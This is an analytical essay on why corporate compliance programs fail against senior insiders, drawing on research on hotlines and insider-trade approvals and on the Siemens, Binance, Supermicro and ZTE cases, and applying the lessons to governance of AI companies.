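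Peterson's account shows why the training log was poor evidence, since the log would have looked the same if he had listened to every word. He had an obvious motive to blame his employer, and his account doesn't prove that the bank's training was useless for everyone else. But even excellent training has limited value for someone who intends to evade a rule, because he already knows what the rule is.

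Companies tend to judge compliance training by how many employees complete it, and call it effective if 90 or 95 percent do. Soltes compares this to rating a teacher by the share of students who hand in their exams. He and Chen argue that it is better to test what employees know before and after the training, and then see whether their behaviour changes.

Chen and Soltes find similar faults in other popular measures. If a company reports that it disciplined five employees last year, the figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether five people broke the rules or 50. The total also doesn't show who was punished, and they have seen companies punish junior staff while protecting high earners and senior executives. Some companies count the messages in which executives praise compliance, even when staff surveys show that employees expect retaliation for speaking up. The surveys are imperfect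 too, because senior people and people who have broken the rules may be less willing to answer them.

The Justice Department published Chen's list of questions for prosecutors in February 2017 and warned that it was not a checklist, but companies quickly used it as one. Soltes saw managers treat it as a manual for building a program and pick out whatever data made their own programs look effective.

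Chen and Soltes propose a statistical remedy. A rise in hotline calls could mean more misconduct or more trust in the hotline, so they suggest that companies combine data on calls, response times and employees' confidence, and use regression analysis to separate the explanations. This could work well for a bank with 50,000 employees, but it is less useful for senior insiders, because a company has one chief executive and perhaps a dozen people with the power to override its controls. An investigator has to look at their decisions individually.

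### Why companies prefer not to know

Companies could measure compliance better, but they rarely try. In *Testing Compliance*, Garrett and Mitchell (2020) argue that a company may rationally avoid finding out whether its program works, because a serious test produces a record of problems that prosecutors, private litigants or journalists may obtain. Without a test, the company can keep hoping that the program works. They call this the "compliance trap".

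Several other factors make companies less likely to test whether their compliance programs work. Regulators and litigants respond to violations they can see, and may give a company little credit for a sound program that failed once. The compliance staff who designed a program risk their reputations by showing that it doesn't work, and may have no budget to replace it. Employees dislike being watched. Many compliance officers are lawyers or industry insiders with no training in how to run an experiment.

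Regulators could insist on testing but seldom do. Garrett and Mitchell suggest that officials who impose a program on a company have their own reasons not to learn that it failed. Outsiders can't easily check whether programs work either. When journalists asked for the reports of the monitors who supervised Siemens after its bribery case, the Justice Department opposed the release, partly on the grounds that it would give rivals a free guide to building an effective program.

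Garrett and Mitchell also looked at what the hundred largest American companies tell the public. Eighty-six described their compliance programs in some detail, 81 put a code of conduct online and 76 described their training. Ninety mentioned efforts to audit or assess compliance, but for almost all of them this meant only that anyone could report a violation and a board committee could look into it. Only a handful described anything more systematic. Garrett and Mitchell acknowledge that some companies may test their programs without disclosing the results, but an outsider can't tell these companies from ones that never test.

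They propose a law that would require companies to report how they test their compliance programs and stop opponents from using those reports in court. Companies would then run blind tests, in which employees receive a realistic task with a known correct answer and don't know that it is a test. Many companies already do this with fake phishing emails. Campaigners and plaintiffs' lawyers tend to resist such legal protection because a company could use it to hide wrongdoing. This objection is especially strong for senior insiders, because the executives who would gain most from secrecy might also control the tests.

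### A test of 250 hotlines

Soltes ran a test of this kind himself, from outside and without telling the companies. Employee tips are a major way of detecting fraud, and American law effectively requires listed companies to have an anonymous channel for concerns about accounting, but nobody had checked on a large scale whether these channels worked. *The Difficulty of Being Good* (Soltes, 2018) uses a random sample of 250 companies from a pool of 685 large and medium-sized American firms.

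He wrote four messages about possible misconduct and had experienced compliance officers check that they sounded realistic. Each message asked for advice about something that might be about to happen, so that the company had a reason to reply. He sent them through web forms, or by email where there was no form. He dropped phone calls after a trial because the people taking them wrote down the same story in very different ways. He sent the messages in random order over two months in 2017 and, about two weeks after each one, checked what the company had done. He counted a message as closed if the company had shut the case without a reply or had not answered within 14 days.

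| Subject | What the message described | Messages sent | Closed or unanswered | Average days to a reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribery | A city council member wants to use the company's car park for his child's school, and could later influence zoning decisions that affect the company | 152 | 15 (9.9%) | 5.1 |
| Financial manipulation | Staff are holding back invoices | 161 | 12 (7.5%) | 4.1 |
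| Harassment | A photograph shows a colleague at a neo-Nazi rally | 164 | 19 (11.6%) | 4.2 |
| Discrimination | A manager gives a client's account to staff who drink with the client, and the sender does not drink for religious reasons | 161 | 18 (11.2%) | 5.3 |

In total, companies closed or ignored 64 of the 638 messages, or 10 percent. The differences between the four subjects were not statistically significant. Soltes concluded that critics exaggerate when they describe hotlines as window dressing and say that companies never follow up on reports.

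Getting through to the hotlines was a bigger problem. Soltes also tried the phone lines and web pages separately, and found at least one obstacle at 49 companies, or 20 percent of the sample. He couldn't test another 19, some of which put their hotline details behind an employee login. Most of the 53 obstacles were on the web. Twenty were links to a hotline provider's general website that didn't show how to reach the right company. Thirteen were incomplete or broken sites. Two phone lines were disconnected and four email addresses bounced.

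Many of these obstacles would only have delayed a determined employee. About 16 of the 53 were of types that Soltes considered serious enough to prevent a report through the affected channel, and some of those companies may have had another channel that worked. Other obstacles undermined anonymity. One company's email address for anonymous reports accepted messages only from company accounts. At another company, an employee told Soltes he had the wrong number, then used caller ID to call him back and offer to take his report.

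Thirty-three companies, or 13 percent, discouraged anonymous reports in their codes of conduct, for example by warning that such reports might be impossible to investigate. Companies with traits that predict weak financial controls were more likely to do this, as were companies with more recent violations. Broken channels, however, were more common at companies with a lower predicted risk of weak controls, so neglect seems a better explanation for them than a plan to suppress complaints.

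The quality of the answers also varied. Forty-six companies gave a definite answer to the bribery question without asking for more information, and 52 percent of them approved the council member's request. One company that refused considered the request a possible improper payment prohibited by its anti-bribery policy. Asked about the invoices, some companies warned of financial fraud, while two sent the employee to human resources.

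The study tests whether companies receive and answer a message, which is only the start of an investigation. Soltes quotes an audit manager at the security company ADT, whose hotline received more than 100 fraud allegations a year. The manager wrote that before 2014 nobody adequately investigated the actionable ones. More than seven calls over two years had pointed to a scheme that eventually cost ADT more than $100,000. Acting on the first call might have kept the loss to $7,000.

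None of the four messages accused a top executive, either. A compliance officer can advise a stranger about a car park at no personal risk, but might respond very differently to a message claiming that the chief executive had hidden a failed safety test.

### Making executives ask first

A hotline works only after somebody has noticed the misconduct. A company can also require senior people to get permission before they act, and trading in the company's own shares is a good test of that approach. Executives often know things about the company that other investors don't, so many companies restrict their trading at sensitive times, such as the weeks before an earnings announcement. Some also require the general counsel, the company's chief lawyer, to approve each trade.

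In *Corporate Governance and the Information Content of Insider Trades* (2011), Alan Jagolinzer, David Larcker and Daniel Taylor examined both kinds of rule. They measured how much insiders earned from their trades and how well those trades predicted the company's later performance. Trades that predict performance well suggest that the insider was using private information.

Insiders still traded during the restricted periods, and those trades were generally more profitable than trades at other times. Where the general counsel had to approve trades, they were substantially less profitable and less predictive. The written restriction still allowed the trades it was mainly meant to prevent, but giving a named person the authority to refuse them seems to have reduced them. This is encouraging because a general counsel usually works for the chief executive. Subordinates can apparently restrain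 their superiors when a rule gives them a clear decision to make.

The comparison doesn't prove that approval caused the difference. Companies that require it may also have more careful executives or stronger legal departments. Share trades are also unusually easy to control. Each one is a separate act, and American executives have to report their trades publicly, so an executive who skips the approval leaves evidence. Copying model weights or releasing a model can be controlled in a similar way if the systems keep good logs. Misleading reviewers about a training run can't, because it doesn't involve skipping an approval.

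A lawyer who must approve an executive's trades has little to gain from approving a suspicious one, since the profit goes to the executive at other shareholders' expense. Requiring approval may work less well for offences that benefit the company, such as a premature model launch, because the approver may hold shares too.

### Telling the two apart at an AI company

The most informative evidence of whether a compliance program works would be a record of refusals that executives accepted. In 2017 the Justice Department published a set of questions that included whether compliance concerns had led a company to stop or change specific deals. An AI company could keep a similar list of launches that reviewers delayed and requests for model weights that security staff refused. For each one, it would record who had asked, what the company gave up and what later happened to the person who said no.

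A reviewer's refusal is strong evidence that a compliance program works only if someone powerful wanted the opposite. OpenAI's 2026 pause doesn't meet this standard, because there is no sign that any executive opposed it. Refusals also mean little unless the company lists the times executives overruled a reviewer, just as a count of disciplined employees means little without a count of offenders. An empty list of refusals could mean that nobody asked for anything improper or that the reviewers always said yes.

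Other evidence can help to separate the two kinds of program:

| Subject | What a paper program can also show | What would suggest a working program |
|---|---|---|
| Discipline | The number of employees disciplined | The share of known breaches that led to discipline, broken down by rank |
| Reviewers | The size of the safety team | Reviewers who refused an executive's request and still have their jobs and authority a year later |
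| Hotline | A phone number in the code of conduct | A test report accusing an executive reaches someone who does not answer to that executive |
| Model weights | A rule that two people must approve access | Staff refuse a surprise request from a senior person who lacks the second approval |
| Release decisions | A signed form | Independent staff can reconstruct who raised which warnings, and who overruled them |
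| Rule changes | A published version history | Written reasons for a change that predate the test result it would excuse |

A company could apply Garrett and Mitchell's blind testing to management override by staging a surprise request for model weights. For example, with the board's approval, a vice president asks the security team for an urgent copy of an unreleased model and says there is no time for a second signature. The file is a dummy, and the board finds out whether anyone handed it over and whether anyone reported the request. The company would learn something about its staff's willingness to refuse an order that it could not learn from any policy document.

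Little of this evidence is public for any AI company. Anthropic's disclosure that it missed a testing deadline is a modest good sign, because the company checked its own conduct and published an embarrassing result. However, the episode did not require anyone to refuse an executive.

Any of these measures could also become mere paperwork. Companies turned Chen's questions into a manual once they could read them, and a chief executive who knew that directors were counting refusals could arrange a few harmless ones. A surprise test is harder to rig, provided the chief executive doesn't know when it is coming.

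## Bribery and sanctions violations that executives directed

The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, oversees the main international convention against bribing foreign officials to win business. OECD (2014) examined 427 concluded cases of such bribery. Managers paid or authorised the bribe in 41 percent of them, and the chief executive was involved in 12 percent. The OECD rejected the idea that these bribes are the work of rogue employees acting alone.

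### What the OECD counted

The sample covers the enforcement actions that the OECD could find from the period between February 1999, when the convention took effect, and June 2014. Each sanction against one person or company counts as a case, so a single scheme can appear several times. Seventeen countries had sanctioned 263 individuals and 164 companies or other entities. American authorities had dealt with 128 schemes and German authorities, who came second, with 26. The OECD had official decisions or settlements for 58 percent of the cases and relied mostly on national authorities' summaries for the rest.

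The 41 percent figure for "management" includes lower-level managers, because the records rarely gave enough detail to separate them from directors, so only the 12 percent figure is certainly about the top of the company. The OECD also grouped people who merely knew of a bribe with those who paid or approved it. Its percentages for the different ranks add up to exactly 100, although it counted a case more than once when people of several ranks took part, so they are probably shares of all the roles recorded, not of cases. If so, managers took part in more than 41 percent of cases.

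The sample includes only cases that ended in a sanction, so it leaves out bribes that nobody discovered and cases that prosecutors dropped because too much time had passed. Executives could be underrepresented as a result, because a chief executive who gives an order in private leaves little evidence. They could also be overrepresented, because prosecutors may work harder on a case that leads to a chief executive.

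In the World Economic Forum's *Who knows when bribes are paid?*, Patrick Moulette, then head of the OECD's anti-corruption division, said senior managers usually knew about the bribes but most penalties fell on "second row employees".

Newer figures barely change this picture. The OECD's *5 key data insights on how the world's largest economies are combatting international corruption* (2026) reports that the convention's members had criminally sanctioned at least 752 individuals and 315 companies by the end of 2024, but it does not give the individuals' ranks. It also reports that new criminal sanctions against individuals fell from roughly 30 a year before 2022 to about 22 a year afterwards, and that much of the recent growth in enforcement came from cases against companies. The OECD has since extended its count to the end of 2025, again recording individuals and entities separately.

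### How Siemens kept paying

The German engineering group Siemens, which pleaded guilty in the United States in 2008, left unusually detailed evidence of why a company's own compliance staff can fail to stop a bribe, something percentages can't explain. The US Department of Justice's *Statement of Offense* contains facts that Siemens agreed were true. The SEC's *Complaint* (2008), from a parallel civil suit by the American securities regulator, adds allegations.

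Until February 1999, German law allowed companies to bribe foreign officials and deduct the bribes from their taxes. Siemens employees sometimes listed bribes on project cost sheets as "useful expenditures" and could withdraw up to a million euros at a time from cash desks in the company's offices. On the day the ban took effect, the chief executive told senior colleagues that the board might be held responsible for offences and should take "protective measures".

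Over the next few years Siemens set up most of the visible parts of a compliance program. The executive committee reminded all staff to obey the law. The company required contracts with agents to include an anti-corruption clause. In 2001 it issued conduct guidelines forbidding "unjustified advantages" and appointed a part-time compliance officer with two lawyers to help. Under its "four eyes principle", two managers had to authorise each payment. The Justice Department described the result as a "paper program".

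The program had no binding rule on business consultants, who passed on much of the money. In April 2000 the general counsel recommended a company-wide list of consultants and a committee to review them. The executive committee rejected uniform guidelines because the divisions had "different business practices". Siemens did not adopt mandatory rules until June 2005.

Many bribes went to consultants for services they never performed. Staff often wrote the consulting contract only after Siemens had won the project and needed a document to support the payment. In the communications division, the managers who requested cash could also authorise its collection, and employees brought empty suitcases to carry it. Some payments went through on one signature instead of two. Some managers signed approval forms on removable sticky notes, which hid their identity from anyone who checked later. The power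 generation division had a confidential payment system that needed no invoices.

The Justice Department counted $805.5 million in payments between March 2001 and 2007 that Siemens intended at least partly as bribes, and another $554.5 million whose purpose it could not establish. The SEC counted 4,283 bribe payments totaling about $1.4 billion.

The SEC alleged that a member of the managing board personally arranged bribes on at least one project. For the most part, though, the court papers show division managers arranging the payments while the most senior executives received warnings and did little about them:

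| Date | Warning | Who received it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2000 | Company lawyers warn of legal risks from off-books accounts | Finance chief and a supervisory board member | Swiss accounts were still active in October 2001 |
| Late 2003 | A compliance lawyer reports on €4.12 million in cash taken to Nigeria and says it was not an isolated incident | Finance chief | He asked the division's own finance chief to deal with it, and nobody checked whether he had |
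| November 2003 | A compliance lawyer describes weaknesses in the compliance organisation | Finance chief, with a request to pass it on | Compliance came off the agenda of the next executive committee meeting |
| May 2005 | Outside lawyers find 126 payments, totalling €190 million, whose recipients they cannot identify | Full executive committee | The committee took no action to investigate further |
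| July 2005 | The compliance office compares its six lawyers with General Electric's 300 ombudsmen | Chief executive and another senior executive | The chief executive ordered an audit, which was still a draft in November 2006 |
| November 2005 | The compliance chief doubts regional officers' claims that they have no consulting agreements to hand over | Executive committee | Nobody looked for the missing agreements |

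The compliance lawyer who looked into the Nigerian cash spent one day on it, but his main finding was correct. His report reached the finance chief, who had the power to stop the bribery but referred the problem back to the division that had caused it. According to the SEC, employees the lawyer had identified kept paying bribes until police arrested them three years later.

The compliance office also had conflicting duties, since it had to punish violations while defending the company against prosecutors investigating those violations. The 2005 rules finally required compliance officers to approve consulting agreements, but many regional officers had other full-time jobs and little training. They also had no reliable list of the agreements, so their power to refuse payments was worth little.

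### What the Siemens board heard

Siemens's supervisory board could appoint and remove the top managers, and its audit committee was responsible for overseeing compliance. In January 2005 a committee member asked the finance chief whether a bribery case in Italy pointed to gaps in the company's controls. He answered that the rules were "comprehensive and clearly written down", although he knew of significant weaknesses. When he was asked three months later about cash held outside the company, he said there was no sign of any such accounts, although he knew such cash deposits existed.

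The compliance chief also left out a criticism when he briefed the audit committee. In May 2005 he told the executive committee that a German prosecutor thought the compliance program existed "only on paper", but he removed that sentence when he gave much the same talk to the audit committee in July. He had been general counsel until 2004, and his career depended on the executives whose conduct was in question. The former chief executive had also become chairman of the supervisory board in 2005, so even a frank report to the top of the company would have reached a man who had received many of the earlier warnings.

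Staff also had reason to keep quiet. The SEC alleged that an employee in financial auditing raised concerns about some internal accounts as early as 2004. The company eased him out of his job and had him work on "special projects" from home until he left in 2005. It then began closing the accounts. Meanwhile, two managers involved in the Italian bribes took early retirement with full benefits, and their division's finance chief left with €1.8 million in severance pay.

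The group finance chief's record is more mixed than his answers to the audit committee suggest. In July 2004 he became the first member of the executive committee to give a strong speech against corruption, and he proposed harsher discipline. In September he complained to colleagues that division heads did not regard the speech as binding, and he asked for a formal rule on consultants, which came nine months later.

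Siemens also restricted the use of employee-controlled and third-party bank accounts in August 2004, and this seems to have worked. The company paid about $192.6 million through slush funds between March 2001 and September 2004, but only $1.9 million afterwards. Withdrawals for bribes from the cash desks fell from $66.6 million to $0.5 million over the same periods. Fear of the Italian investigation may explain part of the drop. But even at a company this corrupt, a control that executives supported apparently closed off two major routes for bribes, although payments through consultants continued.

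### The rebuilding of Siemens

In November 2006, Munich prosecutors raided Siemens offices and employees' homes. The company then hired outside lawyers and accountants, who conducted more than 1,750 interviews in 34 countries. Siemens promised all but its most senior employees that it would not dismiss or sue them if they told the truth. More than 100 people, including many who had previously lied or held back information, came forward under this amnesty and a later leniency program.

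The *Department's Sentencing Memorandum*, from the US Department of Justice, reports that Siemens replaced nearly all its top leaders, including the chairman, the chief executive, and the heads of compliance and internal audit. The company also expanded its compliance staff to more than 500 full-time employees and made all 450 of its auditors reapply for their jobs. The department required an outside monitor for four years and praised the reforms as extraordinary. But it had reason to emphasise them, because it was asking a judge to accept a fine of $448.5 million when the guidelines suggested at least $1.35 billion. Staff numbers also measure effort better than results. The SEC counted $27.5 million in corrupt payments made after the raid, a small fraction of the earlier total.

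Under the new reporting lines, the head of internal audit reported directly to the audit committee, while the compliance chief reported to the general counsel and the chief executive. A future chief executive who wanted to pay bribes would therefore still be the compliance chief's boss, but the auditors could report to the committee without going through that chief executive.

Siemens paid $1.6 billion in combined American and German sanctions, according to the SEC. The joint settlement became a model for other countries. It was the first of 31 coordinated settlements in foreign bribery cases, according to a 2026 OECD study described by anticor.world (2026).

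### Binance and its two groups of customers

Siemens was already paying bribes when it added a compliance program, but at Binance, which Changpeng Zhao founded in 2017, the compliance program and the violations developed at the same time. Binance was the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange by March 2018, and it hired its first chief compliance officer, Samuel Lim, the next month.

American sanctions generally forbid people in the United States to trade with people in countries such as Iran. According to OFAC (2023), the Treasury office that enforces sanctions, Binance's software matched buyers with sellers by price and time, regardless of where they lived. With many American users and some Iranian ones, it was bound to pair them eventually. Binance could have prevented most of these trades by removing either group, but its leaders kept both. Between August 2017 and October 2022, the exchange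 processed about 1.67 million trades that apparently violated sanctions, worth roughly $706 million.

Binance's 2018 compliance policy prohibited business with sanctioned countries "under any conditions", and by October the company had barred new users from Iran, Syria, North Korea and Cuba. In August, however, Lim had told a colleague that Binance still served Iranian customers but had to do it "non-openly". In September he told his deputy that the chief executive knew and allowed it, that the restrictions in the terms of use were "protective language", and that "ceo doesn't want to enforce" them.

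Some of the evidence against Zhao is second-hand. For example, Lim's deputy wrote that Zhao kept saying compliance existed to make Binance "APPEAR compliant". But other messages leave little doubt about what Zhao knew. In October 2018 Lim told him directly that the exchange had users from sanctioned countries and that American authorities might investigate. In June 2019 Zhao explained to a senior employee how American law applied to companies that served Americans or people in sanctioned countries.

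In November 2018 Binance's compliance program began identifying users who had given an address in a sanctioned country, but those users were still on the platform the following April. An engineer repeatedly warned the operations manager about them in 2019, writing that the problem was "a bigger issue than you realize".

### Why Binance kept its American users

Binance earned very little from the illegal trades between Americans and users in sanctioned countries. OFAC estimated its operating income from them in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, and they made up less than 0.0028 percent of its volume. The American customers were the valuable part of the business. In *Attorney General Merrick B. Garland Delivers Remarks Announcing Binance and CEO Guilty Pleas*, Garland quoted a September 2019 message in which Zhao wrote that Binance would have been smaller if it had blocked American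 users from the start. Zhao added that it was "better to ask for forgiveness than permission".

That month Binance opened a separate American exchange, which was supposed to take over its American customers. In May, when managers discussed a notice turning American visitors away from the main site, Zhao had said he would review it himself. He wanted it to hint that they could use a VPN, a service that disguises a user's location, "without explicitly stating it". Binance moved some customers to the new exchange but kept many of its biggest American traders on the main one. According to Garland, staff encouraged these traders to hide their American connections, at the direction of Zhao and other leaders.

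Lim sometimes argued for compliance. In October 2019 he wrote that persuading Zhao to make a "clean block" of American users was a priority because it would remove most of the sanctions risk. But by July 2020 he was telling a colleague that the main exchange could make exceptions for American customers who traded enough.

The *Consent Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2023), which settled a suit by the CFTC, the American derivatives regulator, finds that Lim helped staff and customers get around the company's controls, told employees to discuss American customers through apps that automatically deleted messages, and gave a state regulator false assurances. Lim neither admitted nor denied these findings.

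Lim also passed on instructions that disabled another part of the compliance program. American law required Binance to report suspicious transactions to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit, but the company never filed any such report. According to the IRS, FinCEN found that Lim told staff Zhao's policy was not to report suspicious transactions.

### The penalties and the pardon

In November 2023 Binance pleaded guilty, agreed to pay $4.3 billion and accepted outside monitors. The Record breaks the payment into $2.5 billion in forfeiture and a $1.8 billion criminal fine. The US Department of Justice's *United States v. Changpeng Zhao* describes the plea as the department's largest from a company whose chief executive also pleaded guilty.

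Zhao admitted one crime, failing to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering program. He resigned and agreed to pay American authorities $150 million in total, according to Reed Smith's *Binance and founder Changpeng Zhao plead guilty*. Lim agreed to pay $1.5 million. Zhao kept his shares, but the company's plea agreement barred him from any part in running Binance until three years after the appointment of a monitor, according to the US Department of Justice (2023).

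Binance pleaded guilty to violating sanctions, but Zhao did not. In *Former Prosecutors and Crypto Experts Comment on the Binance/Changpeng Zhao Enforcement Actions*, by Vullo, Ingoglia and colleagues, former federal prosecutor Paul Krieger thinks the published messages make a strong case on their face for sanctions charges against Zhao and other executives, which carry up to 20 years in prison. He acknowledges that the public hasn't seen all the evidence and that prosecutors must prove a defendant acted wilfully. He concludes that the Justice Department is prepared to treat companies more harshly than the people who run them.

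In April 2024 a judge sentenced Zhao to four months in prison, which he served. President Trump pardoned him in October 2025. The pardon would not by itself have lifted the bar on his managing Binance, because that was a term of the company's agreement. But the pardon shows that a chief executive's conviction may not be final, and an executive with political connections might take this into account.

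### Informed but subordinate

Siemens and Binance had little in common as businesses, but compliance staff at both knew what was happening and told their superiors. Those superiors either wanted the conduct to continue or were unwilling to accept the consequences of stopping it, and they controlled the compliance staff's budgets and careers. More investigators or better monitoring software would mainly have given the same executives more accurate reports.

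In another example from the OECD study, an internal audit department reported signs of corruption to the chief executive and recommended an investigation, but the chief executive did not respond. The matter became public because a whistleblower leaked it to the press.

Requiring the general counsel to approve executives' share trades seems to restrain the executives, but refusing such a trade costs the company nothing. Bribery at Siemens and sanctions violations at Binance brought in business, and if compliance had refused, Siemens would have lost a power plant contract and Binance some of its largest customers.

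Compliance staff can also take part in the violations. Siemens' compliance chief seems only to have left out bad news. Lim told Zhao about the risk of serving sanctioned countries, but he had already accepted by then that Binance would serve them quietly. According to the CFTC, he also helped customers get around the controls he was responsible for. A compliance officer who stays for years, knowing about violations he can't stop, becomes harder to distinguish from a participant, which also makes it riskier for him to go to the authorities.

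These cases show how compliance staff fail when executives are determined, but they can't show how often compliance staff fail overall, because an executive who gives up after the first objection never appears in court papers.

### Which AI decisions look like this

An AI company would face the same problem if an executive broke the law to help the business and the compliance staff knew about it. For example, a chief executive might decide to keep selling access to a model in a sanctioned country after the compliance chief had identified the customers. This is almost exactly what happened at Binance. Like Binance, an AI company would have records of where its users were.

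Many of the decisions that matter most for safety break no law, however:

| Decision by an AI executive | Does it break the law? | Who outside the company could punish it |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers in a sanctioned country | Yes, unless the company has a licence | Sanctions authorities and prosecutors |
| Bribing a foreign official to approve a data centre | Yes | Prosecutors in several countries |
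| Skipping a test that the published safety framework requires | Yes, for large developers under California's SB 53 | The state of California |
| Hiding a critical safety incident from the state | Yes, where the law requires a report | The state of California |
| Accepting a doubtful risk assessment | Usually not, if the framework leaves the judgement to executives | Usually nobody |
| Weakening the framework before a release | Usually not, if the company publishes the change | Usually nobody |
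| Moving safety reviewers to other work | Usually not | Usually nobody |

In the first four cases, a compliance officer who fails to persuade the chief executive can at least tell an authority with the power to act. Siemens' managers ignored their own lawyers for years but had to respond when police raided the company. In the last three cases, a safety reviewer may be as well informed and as subordinate as the compliance officer but have no prosecutor to call. There would probably be no raid, amnesty or court papers containing internal messages, so outsiders might never learn that the reviewer had objected.

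Siemens's bribes to foreign officials were legal in Germany before 1999, so a compliance officer could have objected to them only on moral or commercial grounds. After the law changed, the same objection would have been a report of a crime, but the bribes continued for more than seven years, until prosecutors intervened. New AI laws could similarly turn more of a safety reviewer's objections into reports of legal violations, but the reviewer would still need someone outside the chief executive's control who was willing to act on them.

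## Export-control violations hidden from the compliance staff

Compliance staff at Siemens and Binance knew about the violations but lacked the power to stop them. A senior insider can also hide violations from compliance staff, so that honest staff approve things they would otherwise refuse.

Export controls, which restrict what companies may send to which countries, are especially open to this kind of deception. Before approving a sale, compliance staff must judge where the product will end up, and they usually depend on the salespeople and the customer for that information. American prosecutors accuse a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro of deceiving its compliance team, which he denies. The Chinese telecoms company ZTE admitted deceiving outside lawyers and accountants who were examining its conduct on its behalf.

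### The charges at Supermicro

Super Micro Computer (Supermicro) is a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's AI chips. American law requires a licence to send the most advanced of these servers to China. On 19 March 2026, prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment against three people. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Supermicro in 1993 and was a director and senior vice president. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor and broker.

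The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that Liaw and Chang had executives at a company in Southeast Asia order servers as if for the company's own use. It also alleges that Supermicro delivered the servers and that the buyer sent them on to customers in China without a licence.

The $2.5 billion figure usually attached to the case is the approximate value of everything the Southeast Asian company bought from Supermicro in 2024 and 2025, allegedly at the defendants' direction. Prosecutors specifically allege that servers worth at least $510 million went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. According to CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation*, the indictment says the buyer was already Supermicro's eleventh most profitable customer by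 the last quarter of fiscal 2024, when it brought in about $99.7 million.

Supermicro's compliance team became suspicious as the orders grew, and it put holds on shipments and began audits, according to a summary of the indictment, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds removed. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as if the buyer had enough data-centre space for its purchases. When compliance staff asked questions, the defendants allegedly drafted false answers. They also "pressured certain of the U.S. Manufacturer's compliance team members" to approve shipments, according to the indictment, as quoted by CRN.

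In August 2025 Supermicro's auditors inspected a warehouse where the buyer was supposed to be storing the company's servers. Prosecutors say the auditors saw non-working replicas, because the real machines had already gone to China. Some of the replicas allegedly reappeared at a Commerce Department inspection in December.

If the charges are true, seniority as well as deception helped the scheme at several points. An outside smuggler could have forged a lease, but would have struggled to find out what worried the compliance team or to press its members for an approval.

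### What the court has established

Only Sun has pleaded guilty. On 8 October 2026, he admitted four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). He is due to be sentenced in September 2027, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang had not appeared in court as of October.

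Sun's plea makes it much harder to argue that no scheme existed. But it doesn't establish what Liaw knew or did, and a defendant who pleads guilty under a deal often has reason to accept the prosecutors' version of events. Liaw's trial is set for March 2027.

### Was the company deceived?

Supermicro is not a defendant and presents itself as a victim. In *A Letter From CEO Charles Liang*, its chairman and chief executive (Liang, 2026) told investors and customers that the schemes had "deceived both federal authorities and our internal compliance team". The prosecutors' account partly supports him, because filling a warehouse with replicas would have been unnecessary if the compliance team had been part of the plan.

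In August, Supermicro (2026) announced the results of an investigation led by two independent directors. The directors found no evidence that any current member of senior management had known of the alleged scheme, and concluded that compliance staff had acted in good faith. The company dismissed or disciplined employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking its policies.

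These findings are narrowly worded. The statement about current managers doesn't cover Liaw, who had left by then. The investigation also did not find that Supermicro had directly sold controlled products to known restricted parties or locations, but that would be true even if every charge in the indictment were correct, because the direct buyer was in Southeast Asia. The matter also remains open. A federal grand jury and the SEC have demanded documents from the company, and authorities in Taiwan detained four of its employees for questioning in July, according to Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*.

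The offence was allegedly committed for Supermicro's benefit, and the sales counted towards its results, so being deceived did not necessarily mean that the company lost money.

An earlier investigation had missed the alleged scheme too. Supermicro's board had asked a newly appointed director, helped by a law firm and forensic accountants, to look into concerns raised by its auditor, the accounting firm EY. EY then resigned in the middle of an audit in October 2024. It said it could no longer rely on what management and the board's audit committee told it, according to Gerut (2026) in *Supermicro’s cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs*.

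That director reviewed 11 export transactions that EY had noted and found no sign that anyone at Supermicro had tried to evade export controls. She also considered the compliance program reasonable, according to Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro’s co-founder allegedly smuggled $2.5 billion in Nvidia-chipped servers to China*. Prosecutors date part of the alleged scheme to the same year. Eleven transactions is a small sample that may not have included any sales to the Southeast Asian company. If it did, the paperwork would presumably have looked fine, because the false documents were allegedly meant to get such sales approved.

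The board also knew that Liaw had resigned from all his positions in 2018 after an audit committee investigation connected with the company's accounting problems. He came back as an adviser in 2021, became a senior executive again in 2022 and rejoined the board in December 2023. The alleged scheme began around October 2023, according to AsiaOne. Liaw's history would have justified closer checks on sales he promoted, though it does not show that he committed the crimes in the indictment.

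Liaw left the board the day after his arrest. Supermicro promoted DeAnna Luna, its vice president for trade and sanctions compliance since 2024, to acting chief compliance officer. Gerut notes that she reports to the general counsel, who reports to Liang. This arrangement may help her resist a head of sales, but not a chief executive. The independent directors are supposed to oversee the remaining changes to the export compliance program.

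### ZTE's plan and its second secret

ZTE is the better-established case because the company admitted the facts. In March 2017 it pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate American sanctions on Iran, obstructing justice and making a false statement. Between 2010 and 2016 it had sent about $32 million of American-made goods to Iran without licences. The Justice Department said the highest levels of ZTE's management had approved the scheme, which used other companies to hide ZTE's part in the exports.

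Reuters published the first public evidence in March 2012, when it reported on ZTE's business with an Iranian telecoms operator, citing a packing list that included American products. The top lawyer at ZTE's American subsidiary then told the FBI that colleagues had discussed destroying evidence. ZTE stopped the shipments to Iran while American authorities investigated. In November 2013, after a meeting of senior managers chaired by its then chief executive, ZTE made plans to resume them.

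ZTE also hid the resumed Iranian business from people working on its behalf. Its American lawyers were dealing with the investigators, and a forensic accounting firm was examining ZTE's records for the lawyers. A team of about 13 ZTE employees removed the data on the resumed business from the company's databases so that the accountants wouldn't find it. Each member signed a confidentiality agreement with a penalty of one million yuan, then about $150,000. The lawyers, unaware of this, assured the government that the shipments had stopped.

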